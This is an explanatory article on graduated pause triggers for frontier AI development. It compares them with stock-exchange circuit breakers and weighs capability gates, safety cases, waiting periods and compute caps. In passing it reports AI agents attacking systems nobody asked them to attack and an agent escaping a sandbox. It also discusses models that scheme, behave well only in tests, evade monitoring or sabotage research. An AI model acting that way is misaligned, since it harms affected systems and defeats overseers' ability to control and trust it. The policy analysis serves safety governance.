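# Graduated pause triggers for AI development

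## How exchanges halt trading, and what an AI pause trigger would consist of

A graduated pause trigger is a rule, agreed in advance, that slows or stops part of AI development when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. The first crossing brings a mild restriction and a further crossing brings a harsher one, but some work continues at every step. The proposals concern frontier models, the most capable AI systems at a given time, which a small number of companies build.

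AI companies have too little experience with graduated pause triggers to settle whether they can work for AI development, but stock exchanges have used similar rules for much longer. US exchanges have had stepped trading halts since 1988 and had used them on five separate days by 2021. Regulators and economists have studied those days closely.

### The crash of October 1987

On Monday, October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large American companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6 percent. It had fallen 31 percent since the previous Tuesday's close, and shares had lost about $1 trillion in value. President Reagan appointed a task force under the investment banker Nicholas Brady and gave it 60 days to explain the crash. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988) focused more on the speed of the fall than on its cause, given that only 3 percent of publicly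 traded shares had changed hands.

Its main suspect was a strategy called portfolio insurance. Institutions that use it protect their shares by selling stock index futures, which are contracts on the future level of the index, and they sell more as prices fall further. In October 1987 these sales pushed down the price of futures. Traders who profit from price gaps between futures and shares then sold shares, and the lower share prices led to more insurance selling. Other firms expected this and sold first. Kodres points out in *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?* that later studies have questioned how much portfolio insurance contributed, but the worry that selling could cause more selling shaped what followed.

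One of the Task Force's five recommendations was that exchanges adopt circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when prices move by a set amount. A halt would give firms time to settle their accounts and check that everyone they dealt with was solvent. It would also give traders time to think, and let the exchange publicise a shortage of buyers so that some might come forward. The last benefit would arrive before any halt took place. Portfolio insurers had believed that they could sell huge amounts in a short time, and a standing rule would make that belief hard to keep, so fewer firms would build strategies on it. (Whether a known threshold can also do the reverse and hurry people towards it, the so-called magnet effect, remains in dispute.)

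The Task Force conceded that halts can upset hedging strategies and lock investors into positions they want to leave, but it argued that a market in free fall halts anyway. In October 1987 the New York exchange's order system clogged, communication lines jammed and some dealers barely responded. The Task Force thought it "far better" to plan a halt than to let one happen this way. The argument is strong for exchanges, because markets have a limited capacity to absorb one-sided selling. It is weaker for AI, where nothing obvious would stop working on its own if development went too fast.

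John Phelan, the head of the New York Stock Exchange, accepted much of the report but did not endorse more circuit breakers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Exchange Head Backs Panel’s Crash Analysis*. A Reagan administration working group still proposed halting trading when the Dow fell 250 and 400 points. In the Los Angeles Times' *‘Circuit Breaker’ Proposed to Limit Markets’ Volatility*, Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, explained that the halts were for extraordinary events in which the market process seemed to be breaking down, and that officials did not want to interfere with an orderly market that was falling sharply. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the exchanges, approved the rule in October 1988.

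### The present rule

The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) traces several changes to the thresholds since then. In 1988, a fall of 250 points was 12 percent of the Dow and halted trading for one hour, while a fall of 400 points was 19 percent and halted it for two. As the Dow rose, these point thresholds became smaller percentages of it. Exchanges raised them to 350 and 550 points in early 1997, but when the rule first halted trading, on October 27 of that year, 350 points was only 4.54 percent. Trading stopped for half an hour at 2:36 p.m., resumed, and stopped for the day at 3:30 with the market down about 7 percent. SEC staff concluded that the thresholds were far too low, because the Dow had fallen by as large a percentage as the first threshold on 11 earlier days since 1945.

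In April 1998 the exchanges switched to percentage thresholds, set at drops of 10, 20 and 30 percent. These were too high to halt trading during the "Flash Crash" of May 6, 2010, when the Dow fell about 9 percent and rebounded within minutes. Two years later the exchanges lowered the thresholds to roughly midway between the 1998 levels and the earlier ones. The years up to 1997 offer a practical warning for AI thresholds, because a threshold set in fixed units goes out of date when the quantity it measures keeps growing.

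*Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a US government guide for investors, describes the current rule. Halts depend on how far the S&P 500, a broad index of large American companies, has fallen since the previous day's close. A fall of 7 percent halts trading across the whole market for 15 minutes. If the fall reaches 13 percent after trading resumes, trading halts for another 15 minutes. A fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. The first two halts can each happen only once a day and only before 3:25 p.m., while the third can happen at any time. The exchanges ran this version as a pilot from 2012 until the SEC made it permanent in March 2022, in the order *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022).

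During the pilot, the index fell 7 percent on four days, March 9, 12, 16 and 18, 2020, as Covid-19 spread. *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2021), a New York Stock Exchange filing published by the SEC, describes the procedure. Each time, exchange staff opened a conference call with other exchanges, regulators and clearing houses before the index had fallen that far. When it did, automatic messages stopped trading in more than 9,000 stocks and about 900,000 series of options. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the main index futures trade, does not subscribe to the data feeds that carry those messages, so its staff stopped futures trading by hand about a minute later. About 4,400 futures and options contracts traded in those gaps. After 15 minutes, the exchanges began auctions that matched the waiting orders and gave each stock a new opening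 price.

On all four days the index fell further after trading resumed, though its decline never reached 13 percent. This does not count against the rule by its designers' standard. Kodres explains that they hoped a time-out would keep prices from overshooting and did not expect it to change their direction. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group went further and concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. Its members came from the exchanges that operate the rule, which had more reason to reach this conclusion than any other, and its advisers came from large trading firms. The conclusion is plausible, but nobody can observe how those four days would have gone without a halt.

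### Pauses in one stock, and limits on price

The market-wide halt is the least selective tool that exchanges have. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, distinguishes it from trading halts in a single firm's shares and from price limits. A price limit forbids trades outside a set band but lets trading continue inside it. Futures exchanges used price limits long before 1987, because traders must pay their losses every day and a price limit caps how much they can owe.

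American exchanges combine a price limit with a trading halt for individual stocks. They set a band around each stock's average price over the preceding five minutes, commonly 5, 10 or 20 percent above and below it depending on the stock, and nobody may trade outside that band. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. These pauses are much more common than market-wide halts. In March 2020 they affected over 28 percent of the stocks on the two main American exchanges, compared with 1.4 percent that January, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*.

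Anyone designing an AI rule would have to make the same choices. The rule could bind only the company whose model has crossed a threshold, much as a single-stock pause halts trading in one stock, or it could bind every company at once. It could stop an activity or only slow it, as a price limit does.

### How a company makes and uses a frontier model

A pause rule would need to specify which activities it covers, because "AI development" includes several, and a company can slow one while continuing the others.

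AI development begins with pretraining. Engineers show a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, an enormous body of text. They adjust the numbers so that the network gets better at predicting what comes next. This takes weeks or months in a data centre full of specialised chips. Engineers track progress with the pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the network predicts text. A rule could cap the computing power used in a pretraining run or delay its start.

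The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as repairing a faulty program. A grader, often another program, scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Much of a model's ability to do long tasks on its own comes from this stage. A rule could limit how much of this training a company does, or which skills it trains.

The company can then use the model internally, often before any outsider has access. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that four years earlier AI models could hardly write one sensible line of code, and that they now write most of the code the big AI developers use. Some of that code goes into building the next model. A rule could impose a waiting period, during which the company may not use a new model to build more capable ones. It could also set a compute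 cap, a limit on the computing power used for capabilities research, which is work that makes models more capable, as opposed to safety work or serving customers.

Release makes the model available to outsiders, either through the company's own servers or as a file that anyone can download. The company can later cut off access through its servers, but it can't withdraw a file that people have already downloaded. Serving follows release and means running many copies of the model for customers, which earns the company most of its money. A rule could restrict release to selected users, or block certain uses without interrupting ordinary service.

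Outsiders can see a model's release and serving, but not its pretraining, reinforcement learning or internal use. Developers use models internally to help build the next generation, so a rule that governed only release would let that work continue.

### Why the subject became urgent in 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter focused on the automation of AI research. It had 1,134 signatures at first and later reached 1,386. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down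 alone, so the signatories asked the US government to support international work on the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier". In this debate, pacing means deliberately influencing when AI systems of a given capability are created.

The signatories wanted a way to slow AI development in case it became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The Task Force reasoned similarly in 1988 that a brake has to be in place before the emergency. Ilya Sutskever, who heads Safe Superintelligence, signed but thought that pacing would work only if countries did it together, and that a bad implementation could make things worse.

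On the morning of September 12, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The other was an incident, involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. By pacing, he meant taking enough time to make each model safe and having outside evaluators confirm it, not halting training. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that by that evening three other company heads had voiced agreement: Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

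David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, just as quickly objected that slowing down would let adversaries catch up, and dared OpenAI and Anthropic to do it without waiting for the government. If they did not, he said, the whole episode was a bid to shape regulation in their own favour. Amodei had already partly conceded the point about adversaries, saying that democratic countries can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for legislation that would include "speed limits" on AI self-improvement. He still considered an outright pause infeasible and undesirable.

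### The six parts of a trigger

A pause trigger needs more detail than an aim such as "slow down." It needs a trigger variable, which is the quantity to measure, and a threshold, which is the value at which a restriction applies. The rule must state the restriction and name the decision-maker who establishes that the threshold has been crossed and puts the restriction into force. It must also set a duration and a restart condition, which must be met before the restriction lifts. In a graduated scheme, each threshold and its restriction form a stage.

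The table lists the six parts of the American market-wide rule and of an imaginary AI rule. The numbers in the right-hand column are invented only to show what a complete rule looks like.

| Part | US market-wide rule | An imaginary AI rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger variable | Fall in the S&P 500 since the previous close | Share of a fixed set of AI research tasks that a company's newest model completes unaided |
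| Threshold | 7, 13 and 20 percent | 50, 70 and 90 percent |
| Restriction | Trading in all stocks and stock options stops | At 50 percent, a waiting period before the model may help to build its successor. At 70 percent, a compute cap as well. At 90 percent, no new training runs. Safety work and serving customers continue throughout. |
| Decision-maker | No one at the moment of crossing; exchanges' systems apply a rule that the SEC approved beforehand | An outside evaluator runs the tests and certifies the result; the company must then comply |
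| Duration | 15 minutes, 15 minutes, the rest of the day | 30 days, 90 days, no fixed end |
| Restart condition | The time runs out, and an auction gives each stock a price | The evaluator confirms that the company's safeguards pass an agreed test |

The exchange rule imposes the same restriction at every stage and changes only how long it lasts. Trading resumes after a set time, so nobody has to show that the panic is over. The AI rule tightens the restriction at each stage and lifts it only on evidence, so it is much more demanding to run.

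A designer also cannot choose the six parts independently. If the tests take three weeks, the threshold must be low enough that three more weeks of progress do no damage. If nobody knows how to build safeguards that pass the agreed test, a stage with no fixed end becomes a ban in practice, even if the designer did not intend one.

### Differences between the two domains

Trading halts and AI pauses work on very different timescales. On March 16, 2020, the S&P 500 had fallen 7 percent one second after the market opened, too fast for any committee to meet. Training a model takes months, so people have time to deliberate. A 15-minute halt is long enough for an exchange because the tasks, such as checking accounts and collecting orders, are small and familiar. An AI pause would have to allow time for research whose length nobody can predict. Amodei thinks the pause proposals of 2023 made little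 sense because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones of that time. He thinks they can learn a lot from today's models, and that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

A model's capability is also harder to measure than an index level, which is public and which exchanges and traders can follow from moment to moment. Capability becomes known only through testing, so a model can pass a threshold between tests without anyone noticing. The company that built the model usually holds both the model and the results. Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access much like an employee's, so that such measurements can be checked. Exchanges also have a long record to use in setting thresholds. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group counted 16 occasions since 1962 on which the S&P 500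 had fallen 7 percent below the previous close. No comparable record exists to show when an AI system becomes dangerous.

Mistakes in a market are also easier to undo than mistakes in AI development. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that had come in after the four halts of March 2020, and the index gained 9.3 percent on March 13 after losing 9.5 percent the day before. A pause order cannot erase researchers' knowledge that a training method works, and a developer cannot recall a model once it is free for anyone to download. An exchange can halt trading after prices have begun to fall, but an AI trigger would have to take effect before the dangerous capability exists, so its threshold would have to be based on a forecast.

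## The case for capability gates: stop at each level until safeguards are shown

A capability gate is a level of capability that a developer may not pass until it has shown that specified safeguards work. Developers test their models as they build them, and the rule restricts nothing while a model stays below the level. Once a model reaches it, the developer must stop work on stronger models until it has the safeguards for that level. It can then continue to the next gate, which requires stronger safeguards. AI companies have written pause rules of this kind for themselves since 2023. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI and Amodei each proposed gates for the whole industry.

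### Why wait for a gate

Making AI safe takes time, and nobody knows in advance how much. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, separates three abilities that safe development needs. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of capability safely, risk evaluation the ability to track and forecast the danger, and capability restraint the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. A gate connects all three. When tests show that a model has reached the gate's level, development waits there for as long as safety work takes to catch up.

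A gate also places little burden on developers or the public until a model becomes dangerous. Some companies call their gate rules responsible scaling policies, or RSPs. *RSPs are pauses done right*, a 2023 essay, stresses that these policies take effect only when a model has capabilities that bear on risk. Until then, a developer pays for the tests and otherwise works as before, so the public still gets the benefits that a general pause would delay.

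Gates also reward safety work. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, but one used a less efficient training method that leaves its model's reasoning easy for people to follow. That company would fall behind under a cap on computing power, but it may be the only one allowed past a gate.

Some critics of gates accept this argument. According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, gates would give companies a reason to agree to use safer algorithms, even ones that are ten times less efficient. Companies could also keep improving their models whenever the evidence of safety was strong, which would leave more time to use capable AI for safety research. The group, which forecasts AI progress, thinks gates would be ideal if implemented well. But because judgements of risk are subjective, it thinks the rule would work badly under a malicious or incompetent government.

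The case for capability gates assumes that safeguards can make a dangerous model acceptably safe. Amodei believes they can. He says the risks depend heavily on how people build and govern AI, and that the right choices can make them very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If he is right, a company could use every safeguard now known and still fall short at the later gates.

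### From if-then commitments to published frameworks

The idea took shape in 2023 as the "if-then commitment". A company promises to have certain protections in place if a model can do something dangerous, and to stop if they are missing. For example, if a model could give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon, the company must have security that keeps thieves from copying the model and safeguards that keep users from getting that help. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

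Supporters hoped that these promises would become law. *RSPs are pauses done right* argues that governments are very good at extending a safety standard to the last fifth of an industry once the rest has adopted it. OpenAI leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had also written in *Governance of superintelligence* that decisions to deploy the most powerful systems must have strong public oversight, though they did not yet know how to design it.

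The hope has partly come true. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) reports that twelve did so and six did not. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The state enforces whatever the company wrote, so a company with a vague halting clause faces little risk under this law.

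### What the companies promised

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. One criterion was whether a company has a clear policy to pause development when it cannot achieve the safeguards that a capability level requires. Four companies scored 50 percent on this criterion, which means partial coverage with important gaps, and the other eight scored 25 percent or less.

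| Company scoring 50 percent | What it promised | What weakens the promise |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | To "halt further development" at its critical capability level | It made no provision for withdrawing models already in use |
| Anthropic | To pause training of more capable models, and to withdraw a model as a last resort | On deployment it promised only to "act promptly" to reduce the risk |
| Meta | To stop development if safeguards fail | The promise applies only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe |
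| xAI | That it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" | It may also choose not to, and the risk must be "material and unjustifiable" |

The wording is more informative than the scores, since xAI's "may" received the same score as OpenAI's plain promise to halt. The scores also measure only what companies wrote down, and a company could behave better or worse than its framework.

Few of the frameworks contain numbers. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less on giving quantitative thresholds for capability. In one of the rare examples, OpenAI set its threshold for AI that improves itself at five times the 2024 pace of progress, sustained for several months. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of attacks that may get past them. Without one, outsiders can't tell when a company's safeguards are good enough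 for it to continue.

Several companies also made their gates depend on their competitors' safeguards. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, on the ground that doing so would add little to the total risk. OpenAI's framework had a similar clause. This reasoning makes sense for one company, but when several adopt it, each relaxation gives the others grounds to relax too.

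Some of the promises have since weakened. The second version of Google DeepMind's framework defined one threshold as AI that substantially speeds up AI research, for instance to twice the pace of 2020 to 2024. The third version dropped the figure and the dates. It also lets the company justify deployment by comparing the added risk with the risk competitors' models already pose. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally, though Stelling and colleagues credit it with explaining the change at length in public. In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That promise has no threshold or test and depends entirely on what the company believes.

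OpenAI's 2025 framework kept the promise to halt at the critical level, but the company now describes stopping as something to do with others. In *Our principles*, OpenAI expects periods when it must work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. It did act alone once, in September 2026, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". A leading company can therefore halt alone, at least briefly, but OpenAI did so after something had gone wrong, and a gate is supposed to stop development before that happens.

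### The two proposals of November 30, 2026

If a company that stops alone loses ground to those that do not, the obvious remedy is a gate that applies to every company. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman propose that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. A company would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each limit.

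They want such limits even if alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, succeeds completely. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as saying that people may still be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding.

The first gate would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is a sensible place to start because the evidence for opening any later gate comes from observing models, and a good test result is weak evidence once a model can hide what it is doing.

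Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which is the pretraining loss on another scale. Constantin notes that they do not say what the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on the proposal, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is fair to the proposal as it stands, because a company that did not already intend to stop could ignore a limit with no number and no outside judge. If the proposal included both, it would be a real gate, even though the limit is meant to rise.

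Amodei proposes legislation that would let the government block a release, training run or internal use of a frontier model if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and government agencies or outside testers they license would also examine the models. To block a model, the government would have to follow a defined administrative process meant to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. Mowshowitz approvingly quotes two further provisions. States could impose stricter rules in most areas, and companies that complied could still be liable for harm, so they would have a reason to do more than the gate required.

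In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) agrees that the government should have this power, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. But Lifland sees no way to avoid contested judgement calls, given how little anyone knows about assessing these risks.

### How a safety case would open a gate

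The usual proposal for making those judgements is the safety case. *Safety Cases* (2024) defines it as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm if deployed in a particular setting. Six British industries already use the method. The developer has to make the argument, so a regulator can refuse a system without proving that it is dangerous.

Suppose a company wants a new model to write software on its own servers, and the gate requires it to show that the model will not smuggle out confidential data. It could argue this in three ways:

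- **Inability.** The model could not do it. Testers give the model good tools, instruct it to try and show that it fails by a wide margin.
- **Control.** The model might try, but the company would stop it. One team makes the model attempt the theft by every route it can think of, while a second team runs the monitoring. The company reports how often the attempts get through.
- **Alignment.** The model would not try. The company points to how it trained the model, how the model behaves and what researchers find when they examine its internal workings.

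An outside reviewer then looks for the weakest step in the argument. For example, the attacking team may have been less inventive than the model will be, or the monitors may have worked only because the test was short. If the argument holds up under review, the gate opens for that model and that use. Using the same model to run a power grid would need a separate argument.

Inability is the easiest of these arguments to support, but a company usually can't use it once a model has set off a gate by showing a dangerous capability. The company then has to rely on control or alignment, where the science is much younger. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes how the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute is working on this by breaking broad safety claims into smaller problems, which it can work on in parallel and check with proofs and experiments.

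### Whether the science can bear the weight

The AI Futures Project published an objection to the whole approach on the day the two proposals appeared. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) considers a rule requiring a company to convince outside auditors that a model is safe to deploy, and to halt development if it fails.

Westover first supposes that auditors have a magic box that always shows correctly whether a deployment would cause direct harm. Even then, the rule would not prevent some dangers. Thieves could steal a company's methods and build the dangerous model themselves, even if the company never deployed it. A company following the rule might also stop too late, like a driver who plans to brake only near the edge of a cliff and then finds that the brakes are weaker than expected.

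The rule could even make the danger harder to see. A company that fears a bad result has less reason to run tests in which its model might misbehave, or to release models that would show the public how far AI has come. Rival companies and countries also find a promise to stop later hard to believe, whereas a company that accepts a costly slowdown now shows them it is serious.

Better design can address much of this criticism. Amodei's version covers training and internal use as well as release, and it makes outside testing mandatory, so companies could not avoid triggering a gate by choosing not to test. A gate can also require security against theft, and Google DeepMind's framework already ties security levels to capability levels. To address the cliff, designers can set the threshold well below the dangerous level, as Stelling and colleagues recommend, though the right margin still depends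 on a forecast. Westover's point about credibility is harder to answer, because rivals have no evidence that a gate would close if it has never done so.

Westover's other main objection is that the magic box does not exist. Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgement, under heavy pressure to let development continue, and Westover expects them to approve dangerous models. The companies would then carry on as before, with the auditors' approval.

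*AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* illustrates how hard it would be to show that a model is not scheming, that is, pretending to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. Even under very optimistic assumptions, a company would need evidence 13 times as likely to appear if the model were safe as if it were not, in order to reduce the existential risk from about 3 percent to 0.25 percent. Good behaviour in tests cannot provide that evidence, since a competent schemer would behave well in tests too. According to the essay, reaching an 80 percent chance of safety may be much easier than becoming very confident of it.

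The companies' own documents support Westover. Stelling and colleagues gave their measures against loss of control a median score of 6 percent, and a company would need those measures once it could no longer argue that its models were unable to cause serious harm.

A defender can reply that immature science is a reason to keep a gate shut, because the company carries the burden of proof and shouldn't pass without a convincing case. This is logical, but if no company can make that case, the gate is a ban in practice and loses the advantage of a pause that lasts only as long as the safety work. A long pause could delay AI's benefits and let an adversary build powerful AI first, which Westover lists among the lesser problems. The reply also relies on auditors to refuse year after year while companies and governments press them to approve.

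The two sides are closer than the title of Westover's post suggests. Westover agrees that risk assessment should help set the pace of AI, wants researchers to develop it into a mature science, and thinks governments should eventually use it as one input to a broader judgement. The two sides disagree about what to do until then. Gates already work for models that can easily be shown to lack a dangerous capability, and they add almost no burden in those cases. For models that have the capability, the case for relying on gates alone is weak today, because it requires both a science that does not yet exist and auditors who can withstand pressure to approve. Westover thinks recent incidents already show that development at full speed is unsafe, and would start with limits that don't depend on a verdict about any particular model, such as a six-month waiting period for every new model.

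## The case for standing limits: waiting periods and caps on research computing

A standing limit restricts AI development at all times, so it doesn't depend on anyone detecting a danger first. The two kinds prominent in the 2026 debate, waiting periods for new models and compute caps on capabilities research, slow development without stopping it.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls standing limits unconditional pacing, meaning that the same restriction applies at the same strength whatever the models can do. A capability gate is conditional, so it can apply to one company but not its rival, or to a company one week but not the next.

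### Why do without an alarm

A standing limit can be enforced without the science that Westover found missing. An auditor enforcing a 60-day wait has to find out when the wait began and what the company has used the model for since, but does not have to judge whether the model is safe. Two honest auditors with the same records should mostly agree on those facts, whereas they could reach opposite conclusions from the same safety case.

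A standing limit also gives a company no trigger to rush ahead of. Suppose a restriction takes effect once a model can complete half of a set of research tasks. A company whose model completes 45 percent has reason to start its next training run immediately and to dispute the test. If a cap has already applied since the year before, the company faces the same limit at 45 percent as at 55 percent.

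*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that a full pause is hard to time well because nobody can predict when extra time will be most valuable. A pause that comes too early stops development when safety work achieves little, and it keeps people from learning when the critical period will come. The essay argues that measures a regulator can adjust are better, such as a cap that rises at a set rate or a tax with a variable rate.

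These advantages are matters of degree, because someone still has to define which models count as new and which work counts as capabilities research, and companies will argue over both definitions. A standing limit also slows harmless models along with dangerous ones, which capability gates are meant to avoid. That tradeoff makes sense if development at full speed is already unsafe, as Westover believes, but someone who thinks today's models are safe enough has little reason to accept it.

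### How a waiting period works

Amodei wants a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. He treats it as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter training data. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, with no human intervention or understanding. He thinks models can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and that no company should let them.

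As a compromise between the extremes, he suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. During that time, nobody could use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. He compares the rule to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away.

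Anna Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, had worked out a similar rule in more detail earlier that month. It would run as follows:

1. While training a model, the developer regularly saves copies of it, called checkpoints. It sends an auditor a hash of each checkpoint it may want to use. A hash is a short fingerprint of the model's exact numbers, so the developer can't later swap in a better model unnoticed. Filing the hash starts the clock.
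2. For a fixed number of days, the developer may use that checkpoint only for safety testing. It may go on training the model in the meantime.
3. After the wait, the developer may put that checkpoint to work inside the company. A later checkpoint needs its own filing and its own wait.
4. In an emergency, the auditor can release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, for example if a newly patched model could counter one that is already doing damage. A standards body or the legislature then confirms or revokes the decision.

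Wang would start the waiting period at 10 days and possibly raise it to 90, because some problems in more capable models take longer to surface, such as those that appear only in swarms of agents or over long tasks. The rule would cover a family of models once any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. So even this design needs a measure of capability, though only to decide which models must wait.

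Wang also considered blocking the training of the next checkpoint, but decided against it because a block would give developers a reason to pull out fewer checkpoints for testing and would let better algorithms accumulate unused.

The versions differ in what they allow. Wang's rule forbids all internal use except safety testing. Amodei's forbids only uses that would make future frontier models more capable, so the company could use the new model for safety research or office work from the first day. Under either rule, the company may continue its capabilities research with older models, which greatly reduces the time a wait can gain.

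On November 30, 2026, Anthropic adopted a much shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) contrasted this with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends, and described the gap as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to keep pace with rivals and satisfy investors. Amodei said that Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and that even a limited delay prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor.

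Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was scathing about the 14-day figure. If six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point at which people can no longer stop it, six 14-day waits would total 84 days. Häggström also objects that Amodei would not adopt the longer wait without guarantees from competitors.

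In August, the AI Futures Project had suggested a far longer waiting period. Companies would have to wait perhaps nine months after a model finished training before using it for AI research. This would slow research and delay the point when the AI systems doing the research are capable enough to sabotage it, or to align the next model to themselves instead of to people.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post saw two difficulties. Capabilities would build up for months without real-world feedback on how well aligned the new models were, and it would be hard to say when training ends. Wang's hash largely solves the problem of defining when training ends, since the waiting period applies to one exact copy of the model and not to a finished product. The lack of feedback becomes a bigger problem as the wait gets longer, because safety tests can only partly replace what a company learns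 from everyday use.

### How a compute cap works

A cap on research computing requires a way to determine how a company uses its chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes "verified compute allocation disclosures."

The company first logs every job that runs on its chips. Each entry records the number of chip-hours used, the type of chip, when the job ran, and who started it. For a research job, the log also includes the code, the data, and links to any AI agents the job launched. For customer traffic, it records whether the company will use the results in training.

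The company then converts the hours into a common unit, because a new chip does more in an hour than an old one, and sorts the jobs by purpose. AI does part of the sorting and people do the rest. Capabilities research here means any work that makes models more capable, even if the work also helps safety. It includes experiments on algorithms, data preparation, training, and the AI agents that assist with these. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no crisp definition, but they think the exact line matters little as long as nothing outside the category does much to raise capabilities.

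Next, the company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks. The report explains the method, estimates the error, and describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects the company did not count as capabilities research, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. An outside auditor checks all of this. Companies could still hide chips or mislabel work, so Dean and Larsen want the figures to appear where a false statement has legal consequences, first in the safety framework that California requires and eventually in financial reports.

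Only then does the cap itself come in. Dean and Larsen give an example of a company before and after it moves computing power away from capabilities research:

| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic that also feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research that does not raise capabilities, such as safety work | 4% | 11% |
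| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows count towards the cap, so the capabilities share falls from 66 to 20 percent. (The 1 percent is what remains after subtracting the other published figures.) Of the 46 points this frees, 32 go to customers, 7 to checking for misuse and 7 to research that does not raise capabilities. Each of these uses grows about 2.7 times, so safety research gains a great deal relative to its starting share, but most of the computing power goes to customers.

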